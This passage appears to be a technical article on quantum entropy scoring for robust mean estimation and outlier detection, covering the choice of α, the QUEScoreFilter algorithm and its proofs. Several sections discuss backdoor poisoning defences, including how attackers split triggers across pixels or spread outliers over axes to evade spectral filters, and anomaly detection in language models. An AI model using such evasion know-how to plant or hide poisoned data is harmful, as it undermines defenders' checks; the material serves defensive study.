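When the outliers spread over k axes, the overlap drops to 0.60 at k = 10 and about 0.10 at k = 16. At k = 17, with only about 29 outliers on each axis, 1 + 2.4/k falls below the threshold of 1.141. The quiet outliers described earlier, with variance 0.9 + 2.5/k, fall below it sooner, at k = 11. Below the threshold, the overlap tends to zero as d and n grow. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) proves a similar result for a weak signal in much more general noise.

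In general, outliers at distance a are visible on about

k < ε(a² − 1)√(n/d)

axes. Doubling the number of visible axes takes four times as much data. With only 1,000 points, the outliers in the example would disappear once they spread over more than 7 axes.

The count of 16 visible axes is probably optimistic. The theory assumes that the number of special directions stays fixed as d grows, which is questionable for 16 directions out of 100. Bai and Yao also show that when several directions have the same variance, their sample eigenvalues scatter around a common limit like the eigenvalues of a small random matrix. At k = 10 that limit is 1.34, only 0.04 above the top of the clean range, so some of the ten sample eigenvalues would probably fall inside the range.

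Past the threshold, QUE scoring does not quite turn into squared-norm scoring, because it still gives more weight to the directions that happen to have the most variance. With α = 4, a noise direction with variance 1.30 gets between five and six times the weight of one with variance 0.74. If those directions have nothing to do with the outliers, the separation falls to roughly 1.6, slightly below the squared norm's 1.7, so using QUE loses little at this sample size.

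### What an adversary gains and loses by spreading

An adversary who wants to corrupt an average gains little by spreading outliers across several directions. To move the mean, the outliers must be on one side of it. If 10% of the points lie at +5 on a single axis, they shift the mean by 0.5. If they are spread equally over k axes, the shift is 0.5/√k, because perpendicular shifts add up to less than parallel ones. At k = 17, where the outliers can no longer be detected, the shift is 0.12, which is less than the error of about √(d/n) = 0.14 in the mean of a clean sample of this size.

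This holds for other numbers too. Outliers stay hidden only if the variance they add per axis, about εa²/k, is below about √(d/n). Their squared shift is ε²a²/k, so a hidden shift is at most about √(ε√(d/n)). This is the geometric mean of ε and √(d/n), so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. An estimator cannot avoid errors of either size anyway, up to constant factors. The proof of Dong and colleagues' error bound for well-behaved inliers contains a term of this form and splits it in the same way.

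The adversary could keep the shift at 0.5 by moving the outliers out to a distance of 5√k as they spread. But then each axis has about 2.5 extra variance, as much as the single axis had, and the outliers' greater length becomes detectable too. With k = 4, they are 10 units out and have a squared-norm separation of about 7. Spreading the outliers does slow down a filter that removes one direction at a time.

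Spreading outliers across several directions is more useful to an adversary whose damage does not depend on moving an average. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested this in *SPECTRE* with backdoor attacks on an image classifier. They altered one pixel in some pictures of trucks and labelled the pictures as deer, so that the trained network would classify any image with that altered pixel as a deer. In the split version, they altered different pixels in different groups of poisoned images. The defence removed the images with the highest top-eigenvector scores in the network's internal representations, taking out 1.5 times as many images as had been poisoned.

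With 500 poisoned images, this defence removed 471 of them when they all used the same pixel, 172 when they were split between two pixels and 147 when they were split between three. Splitting also weakened the trigger. Altering a single pixel fooled the undefended network on 94% of test images in the one-pixel attack, 83% in the two-pixel attack and 74% in the three-pixel attack. But an attacker can alter all the pixels at once at test time, which raised the success rate to 99% for both split attacks. With 125 poisoned images, the success rate with all the pixels altered was 63% for one pixel, 11% for two and 62% for three, which suggests a lot of variation between training runs.

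The signal can spread over more directions than there are triggers, however. In another test, Hayase and colleagues whitened the representations before scoring them. For a one-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images, the top-eigenvector score left 118 of them in the data, the squared norm left 3, and their version of QUE scoring with α = 4 left none. They attribute this to the poisoned images' effective dimension, the number of directions over which their signal spreads. They say a strong attack can have a large effective dimension even with a single trigger.

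## What does the temperature parameter do, and how should it be set?

The parameter α, the inverse temperature in the physics analogy, controls how many directions contribute to the score. A small α helps detect outliers in unexpected directions but also adds noise to the score from all the ordinary ones. A large α works well if all the outliers lie along the direction with the most variance.

### Counting the directions in use

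Entropy measures the spread of the weights. If U gives equal weight to k directions and none to the rest, its entropy is log k, so exp(S(U)) equals k. With unequal weights, exp(S(U)) lies between 1 and d, and we can read it as the effective number of directions in use. The weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 from the earlier three-dimensional example give 2.3 effective directions.

α works as an exchange rate between variance and spread. Because U maximises α⟨U, Σ⟩ + S(U), a small change in the weights leaves this total unchanged to first order. A change that raises the average variance by δ therefore lowers the entropy by αδ. In the version with exp(αΣ/‖Σ‖), raising the average variance by 1% of the top variance costs about α per cent of the effective directions, so about 4% at α = 4 and 8% at α = 8.

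### A sweep over two groups

The table shows how this trade affects detection in the two-group data set from the previous section. The variance is 2.44 along the 6% group's axis, 1.96 along the 4% group's axis and 1 along each of the other 98 axes. The table uses exp(αΣ/‖Σ‖), assumes the covariance is known exactly and measures separation as before.

| α | Effective number of directions | Separation of 6% group | Separation of 4% group |
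|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 99.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 98 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 85 | 11.8 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 51 | 15.6 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 18 | 16.6 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 17.0 | 0.7 |
| ∞ | 1 | 17.0 | 0 |

The stronger group gains from every increase in α. The weaker group peaks a little above α = 4 and then disappears as α increases further. At the weaker group's peak, the score still uses about 79 effective directions, although only two contain outliers, so α shouldn't be set to make the effective number of directions match the number of outlier groups.

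To see where the peak comes from, let a and b be the weights of the first and second axes relative to an ordinary axis. The 4% group's separation is then

17b / √(a² + b² + 98).

The terms under the root are the noise from the first axis, the second axis and the 98 ordinary axes. Relative to b², the ordinary axes' noise shrinks as α grows, while the first axis's noise grows. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the separation is largest when a² = 98 × 0.96/0.48 = 196, where 0.96 is the second axis's variance above one and 0.48 is the gap between the two outlier variances. This gives a = 14 at α = 4.47, with a separation of 5.4. The peak is flat, and the separation stays above 4.6 for any α from 3 to 6.

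The same calculation works for any two outlier variances λ_1 > λ_2 > 1 and m ordinary directions with variance one. The best α for the weaker group is

α = λ_1 / (2(λ_1 − 1)) × ln( m(λ_2 − 1)/(λ_1 − λ_2) ),

or zero if the logarithm is negative. The best value grows slowly with the number of dimensions. With the same two outlier variances in 1,000 dimensions, it is 6.4.

The best α for detecting a weaker direction falls when more strong directions are present, because each adds its own noise. For example, suppose the data has 100 dimensions, each strong direction has variance 2.44, and one weaker direction has variance 1.96. The best α for the weaker direction is 3.9 with two strong directions, 3.1 with five and 2.4 with ten.

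The best α also falls when the strong group is much stronger. In the earlier decoy example, where the 6% group moved out to 10 units and raised the top variance to 6.94, the best α for the 4% group is 1.7. Even at that α, the 4% group's separation is only 2.0, compared with 1.7 for the squared norm. No choice of α separates a well-hidden group well, so the remedy is still to remove the strong group and score again.

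### The same α in different dimensions

The number of dimensions matters even with a single outlier direction, because the ordinary directions compete with it for weight by sheer number. The effect is easiest to see in Wang and colleagues' version, exp(α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)), where the exponent is 0 for an ordinary direction and α for the outlier direction. The outlier direction's share of the weight is

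e^α / (e^α + d − 1).

The share reaches one half when α = ln(d − 1). That is 4.6 for 100 dimensions, 6.2 for 512 and 9.0 for 8,192.

However, detection needs less than half the weight on the outlier direction, because the fluctuations along the ordinary directions mostly cancel. The separation reaches 71% of its maximum at α = ½ ln(d − 1), half the value above. The next table gives the separation at α = 4 as a percentage of the top-eigenvector score's separation, which is the best possible with a single outlier direction. The fifth column uses exp(αΣ/‖Σ‖) with a top variance of 2.

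| d | α that gives half the weight | Weight at α = 4 | Separation at α = 4 | Separation at α = 4, dividing Σ by ‖Σ‖ | Separation, squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.4 | 64% | 99% | 80% | 18% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 36% | 98% | 60% | 10% |
| 512 | 6.2 | 10% | 92% | 31% | 4% |
| 8,192 | 9.0 | 0.7% | 52% | 8% | 1% |

In both versions, α = 4 beats the squared norm at every size, but the margin depends heavily on the version. An α in Wang and colleagues' version is equivalent to αλ_1/(λ_1 − 1) in exp(αΣ/‖Σ‖), where λ_1 is the top variance. Their α = 4 is therefore equivalent to 4.4 if λ_1 is 10, to 8 if it is 2 and to 24 if it is 1.2. In the two-group data set it is equivalent to 6.8, which gives separations of 16.2 and 4.3 instead of 11.8 and 5.4.

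Dividing Σ by its spectral norm also keeps every exponent between 0 and α, so the top direction's share cannot exceed e^α/(e^α + d − 1), no matter how extreme the outliers are. At α = 4, this limit is 36% in 100 dimensions and 5% in 1,024.

These figures all assume a known covariance. In a real sample, a large α also magnifies chance differences between ordinary directions, which is one reason not to raise α to ln(d − 1) in high dimensions.

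### Where the rule of thumb comes from

Dong and colleagues recommend α = 4 as a rule of thumb, based on testing a range of α values on synthetic points, word embeddings, and images with dead pixels. For each α, they measured how much QUE scoring improved ROCAUC over the top-eigenvector score and the squared norm. They ran 20 trials at each setting, with 20% outliers. On all three kinds of data, the average improvement was at least one standard deviation above zero over a wide range of α.

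This is good evidence about averages, since with 20 trials a gap of one standard deviation is about 4.5 standard errors. It is weaker evidence about any one data set, because if the improvements follow a bell curve with an average exactly one standard deviation above zero, QUE still does worse on about one in six.

On the synthetic data, the best α fell as the number of outlier directions rose. Dong and colleagues explain this by the need for a higher-entropy solution, and the formula for the weaker group gives the same pattern. But when the groups are equally large, all the outlier directions have the same variance, so with unlimited data a large α would split the weight equally among them and do no harm. In those cases the fall probably comes from sampling noise, which makes one direction slightly stronger than the rest.

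All the comparisons with other outlier detectors used α = 4, with only three or four trials each because some of the competing methods are slow. Dong and colleagues chose this value using labelled data of the same kinds, so the comparisons may slightly overstate how well it carries over to new data.

It is also not quite clear which formula the recommended value of 4 applies to. The paper recommends it for an algorithm that divides Σ by its spectral norm, and the fast implementation does the same. But the description of the code behind most of the experiments gives exp(αΣ), without the division. This may only be shorthand, but if it is literal, the difference is considerable. In the two-group data set, exp(4Σ) gives separations of 16.8 and 2.5, and the weaker group's 2.5 is less than half the 5.4 it has with the scaled formula. In the paper's synthetic benchmark with equal groups, the top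 variance is about 1.8, so an unscaled 4 would be equivalent to a scaled 7.2. It is worth checking the code for the division before reusing the rule.

The rule failed on a data set of internet advertisements from earlier work, which Dong and colleagues scored with α = 4 and without whitening. QUE scoring had a ROCAUC of 0.626, compared with 0.539 for the top-eigenvector score and 0.723 for the squared norm. The squared norm is QUE scoring at α = 0, so that setting would have done better than α = 4. The outliers in that data set are individually far from the other points, and the lack of whitening probably hurt too.

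Later users have mostly kept α = 4 but changed its effect. Hayase and colleagues used it in the backdoor test described earlier, and Wang and colleagues used it when they ran the same defence as a baseline, after reducing the representations to 32 dimensions. With their formula, a single outlier direction in 32 dimensions gets 64% of the weight. In the 1,024-dimensional image experiment of Dong and colleagues, the scaled formula could give a single direction at most 5% of the weight.

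*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), which compares ways to flag anomalous test data in language models, describes its quantum entropy score as falling between two limits, both distances from the mean of a trusted data set. One is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance after whitening, and the other is the distance along the largest principal component. α determines where between them the score falls.

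The theory gives little support for any particular finite value of α in detection. Wang and colleagues prove that their filter removes most poisoned clients when α = ∞, but their experiments use α = 4. The proof assumes that the poisoned representations form a single Gaussian cluster, displaced from the clean one in one direction. In that case the top eigenvector is the right direction to use, so the theorem does not show whether a finite α helps when there are several clusters.

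### An exponent that grows

Dong and colleagues' mean-estimation algorithm scores the data many times and adds to the exponent each round, so it doesn't rely on a single α. It starts by weighting all directions equally, as at α = 0. Each round then adds the current covariance to the exponent, multiplied by a step size of about 1/(1.1‖Σ‖), where ‖Σ‖ is measured at the start. This step size keeps any direction's exponent from growing by more than one per round. If the data did not change, the weights after four rounds would be those of exp(αΣ/‖Σ‖) with α between about 3.3 and 4.

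The algorithm reduces the weight of high-scoring points between rounds, so the data change as it runs. Once it has reduced the weight of a strong group, that group's direction adds less to the exponent, and the exponents of weaker directions can catch up. The number of rounds is proportional to log d, which is enough for a persistent direction to build up an exponent of order ln d. A direction needs an exponent of about that size to receive half the total weight when there are d − 1 other directions.

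A moderate α is a compromise for detecting outliers in a single pass, where no later round can correct a bad choice. A user who is willing to remove points and score again can use a larger α.

### Choosing α without labels

Most people looking for outliers have no labels, so they cannot compute a ROCAUC or repeat the 2019 sweeps on their own data. The optimisation problem behind the score finds the best weights for a given α, but it cannot be used to compare different values of α. The average score cannot be used to choose α either, because it rises with α even on clean data.

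Choosing the α that best separates high scores from low ones has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues measure this separation to guess which class an attacker is targeting. They divide the average score above the removal threshold by the average score below it and look for classes where the ratio is large. This makes sense for comparing classes at the same α. But on clean Gaussian data in 100 dimensions, with the threshold at the top 10%, the ratio is about 1.3 at α = 0 and about 7 at α = ∞, where the scores have a much longer tail. A user who picked the α with the largest ratio would tend to pick a very large one even with no outliers. Dividing by the ratio for a clean sample at the same α would correct for this.

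The eigenvalues are more useful, and computing them requires no labels. After whitening, a user can compare them with the upper limit for clean data, (1 + √(d/n))². If none exceeds that limit, tuning α can help little, and the squared norm is a safe choice. If one is far above it, a large α does little harm. If two stand out, the formula for the weaker group gives a starting value for α in exp(αΣ/‖Σ‖), since it uses only the eigenvalues and the number of ordinary directions. This starting value comes from a simple model in which each group has its own direction, and no experiments support it.

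When a few unequal eigenvalues stand out clearly, weighting their directions equally and ignoring the rest would separate the weakest group better than exponential weights with any α. Exponential weights are more useful when there is no obvious cutoff.

The user needs a clean sample for whitening anyway, and can tune α by setting part of that sample aside, adding artificial outliers to it, and testing a range of α values against the known labels. The chosen α is only as reliable as the artificial outliers are similar to the real ones, and an attacker has every reason to make the real ones different.

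Trying several values of α takes little extra computation if the eigenvectors are already available, because each point's squared projections stay the same and only the weights in the sum change. A point that ranks high at α = 1 but much lower at α = 8 probably deviates along a weaker direction or has a large norm, and it may be worth inspecting even though using α = 8 alone would have missed it.

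## How does the score yield a fast and accurate estimate of the mean?

QUE scores can replace the top-eigenvector scores in the filter. Each round lowers the weights of the points with high scores, and once no direction has a suspiciously large variance, the filter returns the weighted average of the points as its estimate of the mean. Dong and colleagues, who call this algorithm QUEScoreFilter, proved that its error due to outliers does not grow with the number of dimensions d, and that its running time is proportional to nd, the size of the data, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier algorithms with this guarantee on the error were slower by a power of d or of 1/ε.

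### The steps

Each point X_i has a weight w_i, which starts at 1/n and can only decrease. The weighted mean μ(w) is the sum of the w_iX_i divided by the total weight, and the weighted covariance M(w) is the sum of the matrices w_i(X_i − μ(w))(X_i − μ(w))ᵀ. The basic version assumes the inliers' distribution has variance at most one in every direction. If the known bound is different, the user rescales the data first.

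1. Prune the far points. Pick a point at random. If more than half of the data lie within distance 2r of it, keep everything within 4r and drop the rest. Otherwise pick again. The radius r is √(4dn/δ), where δ is now the probability of failure that the user accepts.
2. Give every remaining point the weight 1/n.
3. Begin an epoch by estimating λ, the spectral norm of M(w). If λ is at most 100γ_2, return μ(w) and stop. Here γ_2 is a bound on the spectral norm of the inliers' sample covariance, which is a constant once n is large enough.
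4. Score the points with the current density matrix U, which at the start of an epoch weights all directions equally. If the weighted total of the scores is at most λ/5, leave the weights alone. Otherwise lower the weights of high-scoring points until the total is at most a quarter of what it was.
5. Add the new M(w) to a running sum, and form the next U from the exponential of that sum.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the spectral norm has fallen to two thirds of λ, then begin a new epoch with an empty sum.

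The pruning removes only extreme outliers. With 512 dimensions, 50,000 points and δ = 0.01, the radius r is about 100,000, while a typical inlier lies within about 23 of the mean. The pruning is meant to cap the starting spectral norm, which limits the number of epochs.

### A small covariance guarantees a good mean

The algorithm stops when the covariance is small, so the proof must show that the weighted mean is then close to the true mean. The first section showed that outliers cannot shift the mean far without adding variance. The proof must extend that argument to weighted points and to an adversary who deletes points.

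μ(w) can differ from the true mean μ for three reasons: the inliers' sampling error, the weight the filter has removed from inliers, and the weight that remains on outliers. The filter never removes more weight from inliers than from outliers, as shown below. Since the outliers started with at most ε, the removed inlier weight and the remaining outlier weight are each at most ε.

Take any group of points with total weight at most ε, and any direction v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the group's pull on the mean along v is at most

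√(group's weight) × √(sum of w_i(v·(X_i − μ(w)))² over the group) ≤ √(ε‖M(w)‖).

A light group can therefore pull the mean far only if the spectral norm is large. The same inequality, with the inliers' covariance in place of M(w), covers the weight taken from inliers. Putting the pieces together, Dong and colleagues obtain

‖μ(w) − μ‖ ≤ (√(εγ_2) + (1 + ε)γ_1 + 2√(ε‖M(w)‖)) / (1 − 2ε),

where γ_1 is the distance between the inliers' average and μ.

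With ε = 0.05, γ_2 = 1 and γ_1 = 0, a spectral norm of 1.1 guarantees an error below 0.77. The first section had a much smaller figure for the same norm, about 0.09, because it assumed that the inliers had variance exactly one. Here their variance is only bounded above, so outliers may account for more of the total. If the inliers' variance along v were 0.1, outliers could add one unit of variance there without pushing the total past 1.1.

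Bounded variance allows heavy tails, so a few genuine points may lie far enough out to distort the inliers' covariance. The proof therefore treats any point farther than √(e²d/ε) from the mean (about 275 units for d = 512 and ε = 0.05) as corrupted. By Markov's inequality such points are rare, and with probability at least 1 − exp(−εn) they make up at most another ε of the data. So the estimate of the mean can be good even if some genuine points are removed and outliers whose effects happen to cancel remain.

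### Outliers hold most of the score

Lowering the weights of high-scoring points helps only if the outliers, at least collectively, have the high scores. The weighted total of the scores is ⟨U, M(w)⟩, the variance averaged over directions using U's weights. The inliers contribute to this total in two ways. Their scatter around their own mean adds at most about γ_2, because U's weights sum to one. The squared distance between their mean and μ(w) adds at most a constant times γ_1² + γ_2 + ε‖M(w)‖, by the bound above.

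If the spectral norm is many times larger than γ_2 and γ_1², and ε is small, both of the inliers' contributions are small compared with the spectral norm. The filter acts only if the total exceeds a fifth of the norm (step 4), so when it acts, the outliers must account for nearly all of the total. In the published proof, the inliers' share is at most about 11%.

The paper's threshold of 100γ_2 in step 3 is too small for that proof. The inequalities behind the 11% allow at least 11γ_2 for the inliers and require this allowance to be at most a sixtieth of the spectral norm, so the threshold must be at least 660γ_2. Raising it repairs the proof and increases the final error by only a constant factor.

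Even with a threshold of 100, the algorithm as written does not help with moderate corruption. In the first section's 100-dimensional example, the outliers shift the mean by 0.5 and raise the top variance to 5.7, so QUEScoreFilter would accept the data set at once and return the ordinary mean.

Lowering the threshold alone does not work. In the two-group data set of the third section, the top variance is 2.44 and U starts with equal weights on 100 directions. The average score is then 1.02, well above a fifth of 2.44, so the filter would act. But the outliers hold only 12% of the total score, so most of the weight removed would come from inliers. The version for well-behaved data, described below, avoids this by using the excess over one.

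### Lowering the weights

The scores are just n non-negative numbers, so this step is a one-dimensional problem. Dong and colleagues solve it with a routine called 1DFilter. One pass multiplies each weight by

1 − τ_i/τ_max,

where τ_max is the largest score. The routine repeats the pass until the weighted total of the scores has fallen to a quarter of its starting value.

In one pass, a point loses weight w_iτ_i/τ_max, so a group of points loses weight in proportion to its share of the total score. The outliers lose more weight than the inliers as long as they account for more than half of the total. The inliers account for at most about 11% of the total at the start, and their contribution can only shrink. The routine stops when the total has fallen to 25% of its starting value, while the inliers still account for less than half of what remains.

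For example, take 100 points of weight 0.01. Ninety inliers score 1, nine outliers score 40 and one outlier scores 400. The weighted total is 0.9 + 3.6 + 4 = 8.5, so the target is a quarter of that, 2.125. The first pass removes the highest-scoring point's weight, and every pass multiplies the other outliers' weights by 0.9 and the inliers' weights by 0.9975. Eleven passes bring the total to about 2.0. By then the outliers have lost 0.072 of weight and the inliers 0.024.

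One extreme score makes each pass reduce the other points' weights by less, and an adversary could use this to make the routine slow. But t passes multiply point i's weight by (1 − τ_i/τ_max)^t, which a computer can evaluate directly for any t, so the routine finds the right t by binary search. A short calculation shows that τ_max/(0.25eσ) passes always suffice, where σ is the starting total and e ≈ 2.718. This bound is about 69 in the example, so the search tries only six or seven values.

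Dong and colleagues also analyse a random version, which deletes each point outright with probability τ_i/τ_max. It may occasionally remove slightly more inliers than outliers, and its proven running time is longer by logarithmic factors. They note that it more closely resembles earlier filters and the outlier detection in their experiments.

### Why a few rounds are enough

Each filtering step makes the average variance under the current U small. If U concentrates on one direction, the spectral norm can still be large, because another direction may have nearly as much variance as the first had before filtering. This slows down the one-direction filter. The proof that QUE scoring avoids this problem uses a bound from the theory of repeated games.

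In round t of the game, a player chooses a density matrix U_t without knowing what comes next. The player then sees a matrix F_t and earns ⟨U_t, F_t⟩. The matrix multiplicative weights rule is to choose

U_t = exp(α(F_0 + … + F_{t−1})) / tr exp(α(F_0 + … + F_{t−1})).

Somebody who knew all the matrices in advance, but had to stick to a single direction, could earn at most the spectral norm of their sum. The rule's regret is the gap between this and what the player earns. Provided that α‖F_t‖ ≤ 1 in every round, a known bound on the regret gives

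‖F_0 + … + F_{T−1}‖ ≤ 2(⟨U_0, F_0⟩ + … + ⟨U_{T−1}, F_{T−1}⟩) + (log d)/α.

The last term is the cost of starting with equal weights on d directions.

In QUEScoreFilter, F_t is the weighted covariance after the filtering in round t, and α is 1/(1.1λ). The algorithm turns the usual purpose of the bound round. Normally one wants the player to earn a lot, and the bound shows that the player does nearly as well as the best direction. Here the filtering keeps the player's earnings low in every round, so the bound shows that even the best direction has little total variance. (In one place the paper prints the exponent with a minus sign. Code that copied it would give the most weight to the directions with the least variance.)

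Let M_0 be the covariance at the start of the epoch. Each round's earnings are at most 0.31‖M_0‖. If the filter did not act, the total was already below about a quarter of ‖M_0‖. If it did act, the total fell to a quarter of its previous value, and the allowance for approximate scores makes this 0.31. Substituting into the bound,

‖F_0 + … + F_{T−1}‖ ≤ 0.62T‖M_0‖ + ‖M_0‖ log d.

The weights only go down, so the variance along every direction can only go down too. Every F_t is thus at least as large, in every direction, as the covariance M_T after the last round, and the left side is at least T‖M_T‖. Dividing by T gives

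‖M_T‖ ≤ (0.62 + (log d)/T)‖M_0‖.

For the norm to fall to two thirds of its starting value, (log d)/T must be at most about 0.047, so T must be at least about 21 log d. The next epoch starts from this lower norm, and the same argument applies.

### Counting the rounds

The proof outline in the paper's introduction uses 20 log d rounds per epoch, which is about 125 for d = 512. The constants in the detailed proof give about 134 rounds. The one-direction filter may need up to 512.

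This comparison overstates QUE scoring's advantage, because 125 rounds is the bound for only one epoch. In the example above, the pruning in step 1 allows a starting spectral norm of up to about 1.6 × 10¹¹, and reducing it by a third per epoch takes 53 epochs to reach 100. The bound on the total is then about 7,000 rounds, so the proof doesn't guarantee an advantage at d = 512. The advantage appears as d grows, because doubling d adds about 14 rounds to each epoch but doubles the number of directions that a one-direction filter may have to visit.

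Actual runs can be much shorter than the bound, because the algorithm checks the norm every round and ends the epoch early. Suppose that 50 of the 512 directions have variance 1,000, each because of its own equally large group of outliers, and the rest have variance one. In the first round, U gives the 50 directions a tenth of the weight and the average score is about 99. This is below the threshold of 200, a fifth of the top variance, so the filter leaves the points' weights unchanged. In the second round, U gives the 50 directions 21% of the weight and the average score rises to 212, which is above the threshold. The filter then removes nearly all the weight of all 50 groups in that round, because they have similar scores. A filter that uses one direction at a time would need about 50 rounds if the groups differed slightly in strength.

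With only one bad direction, QUEScoreFilter is slower than the one-direction filter, which would find that direction immediately. QUEScoreFilter first filters in the seventh round, because the bad direction's exponent must grow large enough to outweigh the other 511 directions.

The epochs handle groups of outliers with different strengths. A group that adds a variance of 10 gets almost no weight next to one that adds 1,000, but it gets substantial weight once earlier epochs have reduced the top variance to its level. This is the same remedy as removing the strong group and scoring again, with a proof that logarithmically many repetitions are enough.

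### How accurate the estimate is

Dong and colleagues prove one theorem for inliers with bounded covariance and a stronger one for inliers whose distribution is isotropic (its covariance is the identity) and sub-Gaussian (its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's). Both theorems assume that ε is below some small, unspecified constant. The error bounds in the table hold up to constant factors.

| | Bounded covariance | Isotropic, sub-Gaussian |
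|---|---|---|
| Error due to outliers | √ε | ε√log(1/ε) |
| Error due to sampling | √(d/(nδ)) + √(d(log d + log(1/δ))/n) | √((d + log(1/δ))/n) |
| Probability of failure | δ + exp(−εn) | δ |
| Running time, up to logarithmic factors in n and d | nd log(1/δ) | nd log(1/δ) |

When the covariance is bounded, no estimator can guarantee an error below order √ε, even with unlimited data. The term √(d/n) is also unavoidable, even without corruption. The extra log d and the dependence on δ are not optimal. If all constants were one, with d = 512, n = 50,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the outlier term would be 0.22 and the two sampling terms 1.0 and 0.33. Most of the error bound at 99% confidence would then come from the term with δ in the denominator, which grows tenfold each time δ shrinks a hundredfold.

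For isotropic sub-Gaussian data, the same numbers give an error of 0.09 from the outliers and 0.10 from sampling. The sampling term is the best possible up to a constant. The outlier term is larger than the optimum, which is of order ε, by a factor of √log(1/ε). The Tukey median reaches that optimum but is intractable to compute. Dong and colleagues cite lower bounds for statistical-query algorithms, which access the data only through estimated averages, as evidence that no fast algorithm can close the gap. They also cite evidence that fast algorithms need to know the covariance to get the error below √ε.

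### The version for well-behaved data

Because the inliers' covariance is known to be the identity, the sub-Gaussian version of the algorithm can look for much smaller anomalies. It measures progress by ‖M(w) − I‖ and stops when this is of order ε log(1/ε), plus a sampling term, whereas the basic version stops at a constant.

The inliers' scores average about one, so when the outliers add only 0.1 to the total, the inliers hold about ten elevenths of it. If the algorithm lowered all the weights in proportion to the scores, most of the weight it removed would come from inliers. It therefore sorts the points by score and applies 1DFilter only to the top 2ε fraction by weight. Because the inliers have sub-Gaussian tails, the most extreme 2ε fraction of them contributes only about ε log(1/ε) to the variance along any direction. If the total exceeds one by several times that amount, the outliers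 must hold most of the score within the top group.

The decision to filter also depends on the excess ⟨M(w) − I, U⟩, whereas the basic version uses the whole total. In the two-group data set, this excess is 0.024 in the first round, far below a fifth of the largest excess variance, which is 1.44, so the algorithm would increase the exponent before changing the weights.

The better error rate follows from the same relation between variance and shift. An excess variance of ε log(1/ε) allows a shift of about √(ε × ε log(1/ε)), which is ε√(log(1/ε)). The user has to supply ε because it sets the size of the top group. In the bounded-covariance version, an upper bound on ε is enough, but the guarantee is correspondingly weaker.

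### Two rivals from the same year

Before QUE scoring, Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge developed a mean estimator that runs in nearly linear time when ε is a constant. It uses solvers for semidefinite programs, which are optimisation problems over matrices, to search directly for the weights that make the covariance small. Dong and colleagues give its running time as about nd/ε⁶. At ε = 0.05, the factor 1/ε⁶ is 64 million. For small ε, the filter's bound of nd² was better.

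Depersin and Lecué independently reached nearly-linear time in *Robust subgaussian estimation of a mean vector in nearly linear time* (2019), also with semidefinite programming. For inliers with bounded covariance, their confidence intervals are as tight as those for Gaussian data, whereas Dong and colleagues' bound has a looser √(d/(nδ)) term.

Dong and colleagues also found a simple trick implicit in that work, which they concede weakens their own claim to speed. The trick is to split the data at random into 10εn buckets of 1/(10ε) points each and replace each bucket with its average. Averaging keeps the mean and divides the covariance by the bucket size, so the inliers' covariance falls to at most 10ε. The adversary altered only εn points, so it can spoil at most εn buckets, a tenth of the total. For example, with 100,000 points and ε = 0.01, there are 10,000 buckets of ten points, and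 at most 1,000 are bad.

The corrupted fraction is now a tenth whatever ε was, so a factor of 1/ε⁶ in an algorithm's running time becomes a constant. The algorithm's error is of order √0.1 × √(10ε) = √ε. With bucketing, the older algorithm of Cheng and colleagues therefore matches QUEScoreFilter's running time and error for bounded covariance, up to logarithmic factors.

The bucketing trick cannot achieve the sharper rate of ε√log(1/ε). Even for Gaussian inliers, a tenth of the buckets are bad and the good ones have standard deviation √(10ε), so an error of order 0.1 × √(10ε) ≈ 0.3√ε is unavoidable. QUEScoreFilter's sub-Gaussian version achieves the sharper rate, and its running time does not grow as ε shrinks. It is also simpler. Both rivals need semidefinite solvers, which Dong and colleagues considered not yet practical in 2019, but they could run their own scoring rule on data with thousands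 of dimensions.

### One problem behind several estimators

The argument above uses a game over directions. Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*, showed that a game over the data points also explains the older one-direction filter. They first separate the computation from the statistics by defining a problem called spectral sample reweighing. Given any n points, the task is to find a centre and a set of weights, each at most 1/((1 − 3ε)n), that bring the spectral norm of the weighted covariance within a constant factor of the smallest value achievable with weights of at most 1/((1 − ε)n).

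In the version of the filter by Hopkins and colleagues, each round computes the top-eigenvector scores and multiplies every weight by 1 − τ_i/(2ρ), where ρ is an upper bound on the scores. It then adjusts the weights to respect the cap. A regret bound for ordinary multiplicative weights shows that the average score over all rounds is not much larger under these weights than under any fixed weighting. One such weighting is uniform on the inliers, which have small variance in every direction. The spectral norm is therefore small on average over the rounds, and the algorithm returns the best round. Hopkins and colleagues get within a factor of 60 of the target.

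In this view, QUEScoreFilter plays both games, since 1DFilter applies the same kind of multiplication to the points and the density matrix applies the matrix version to the directions. The proven upper bound for the one-direction filter is 160d rounds, or about 82,000 for d = 512. This is a fairer comparison with the 7,000 for QUEScoreFilter, which is also a proven upper bound. With the tighter pruning that Hopkins and colleagues use, QUEScoreFilter's bound would fall to roughly 2,500.

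The reduction by Hopkins and colleagues also improves the dependence on δ. In heavy-tailed mean estimation, no adversary corrupts the data. The distribution is assumed only to have finite covariance, and the goal is a small error with very high probability. Lugosi and Mendelson had shown that the estimate should be a point that lies close to most of the data after projection onto any line. Hopkins and colleagues proved that such a point is equivalent, up to constants, to a centre around which some reweighting of the data has small covariance. A single call to any algorithm for spectral sample reweighing therefore gives the optimal error rate for both corrupted and heavy-tailed data. Adapted to this problem, QUE scoring takes time of order nd log(1/ε), up to further logarithmic factors.

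Dong and colleagues left open whether their techniques extend from means to covariances. Li and Ye studied fast robust covariance estimation for Gaussian inliers in *Robust Gaussian Covariance Estimation in Nearly-Matrix Multiplication Time* (2020).

*Robust and Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2021) uses the same scores while requiring that the output reveal little about any one person's data. Its algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the covariance matrices before computing the scores, and runs O(log d) epochs of O(log d) rounds. Keeping the number of rounds small also helps with privacy, because each additional access to the data uses up some of the allowed privacy loss.

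### Matrix powers in place of the exponential

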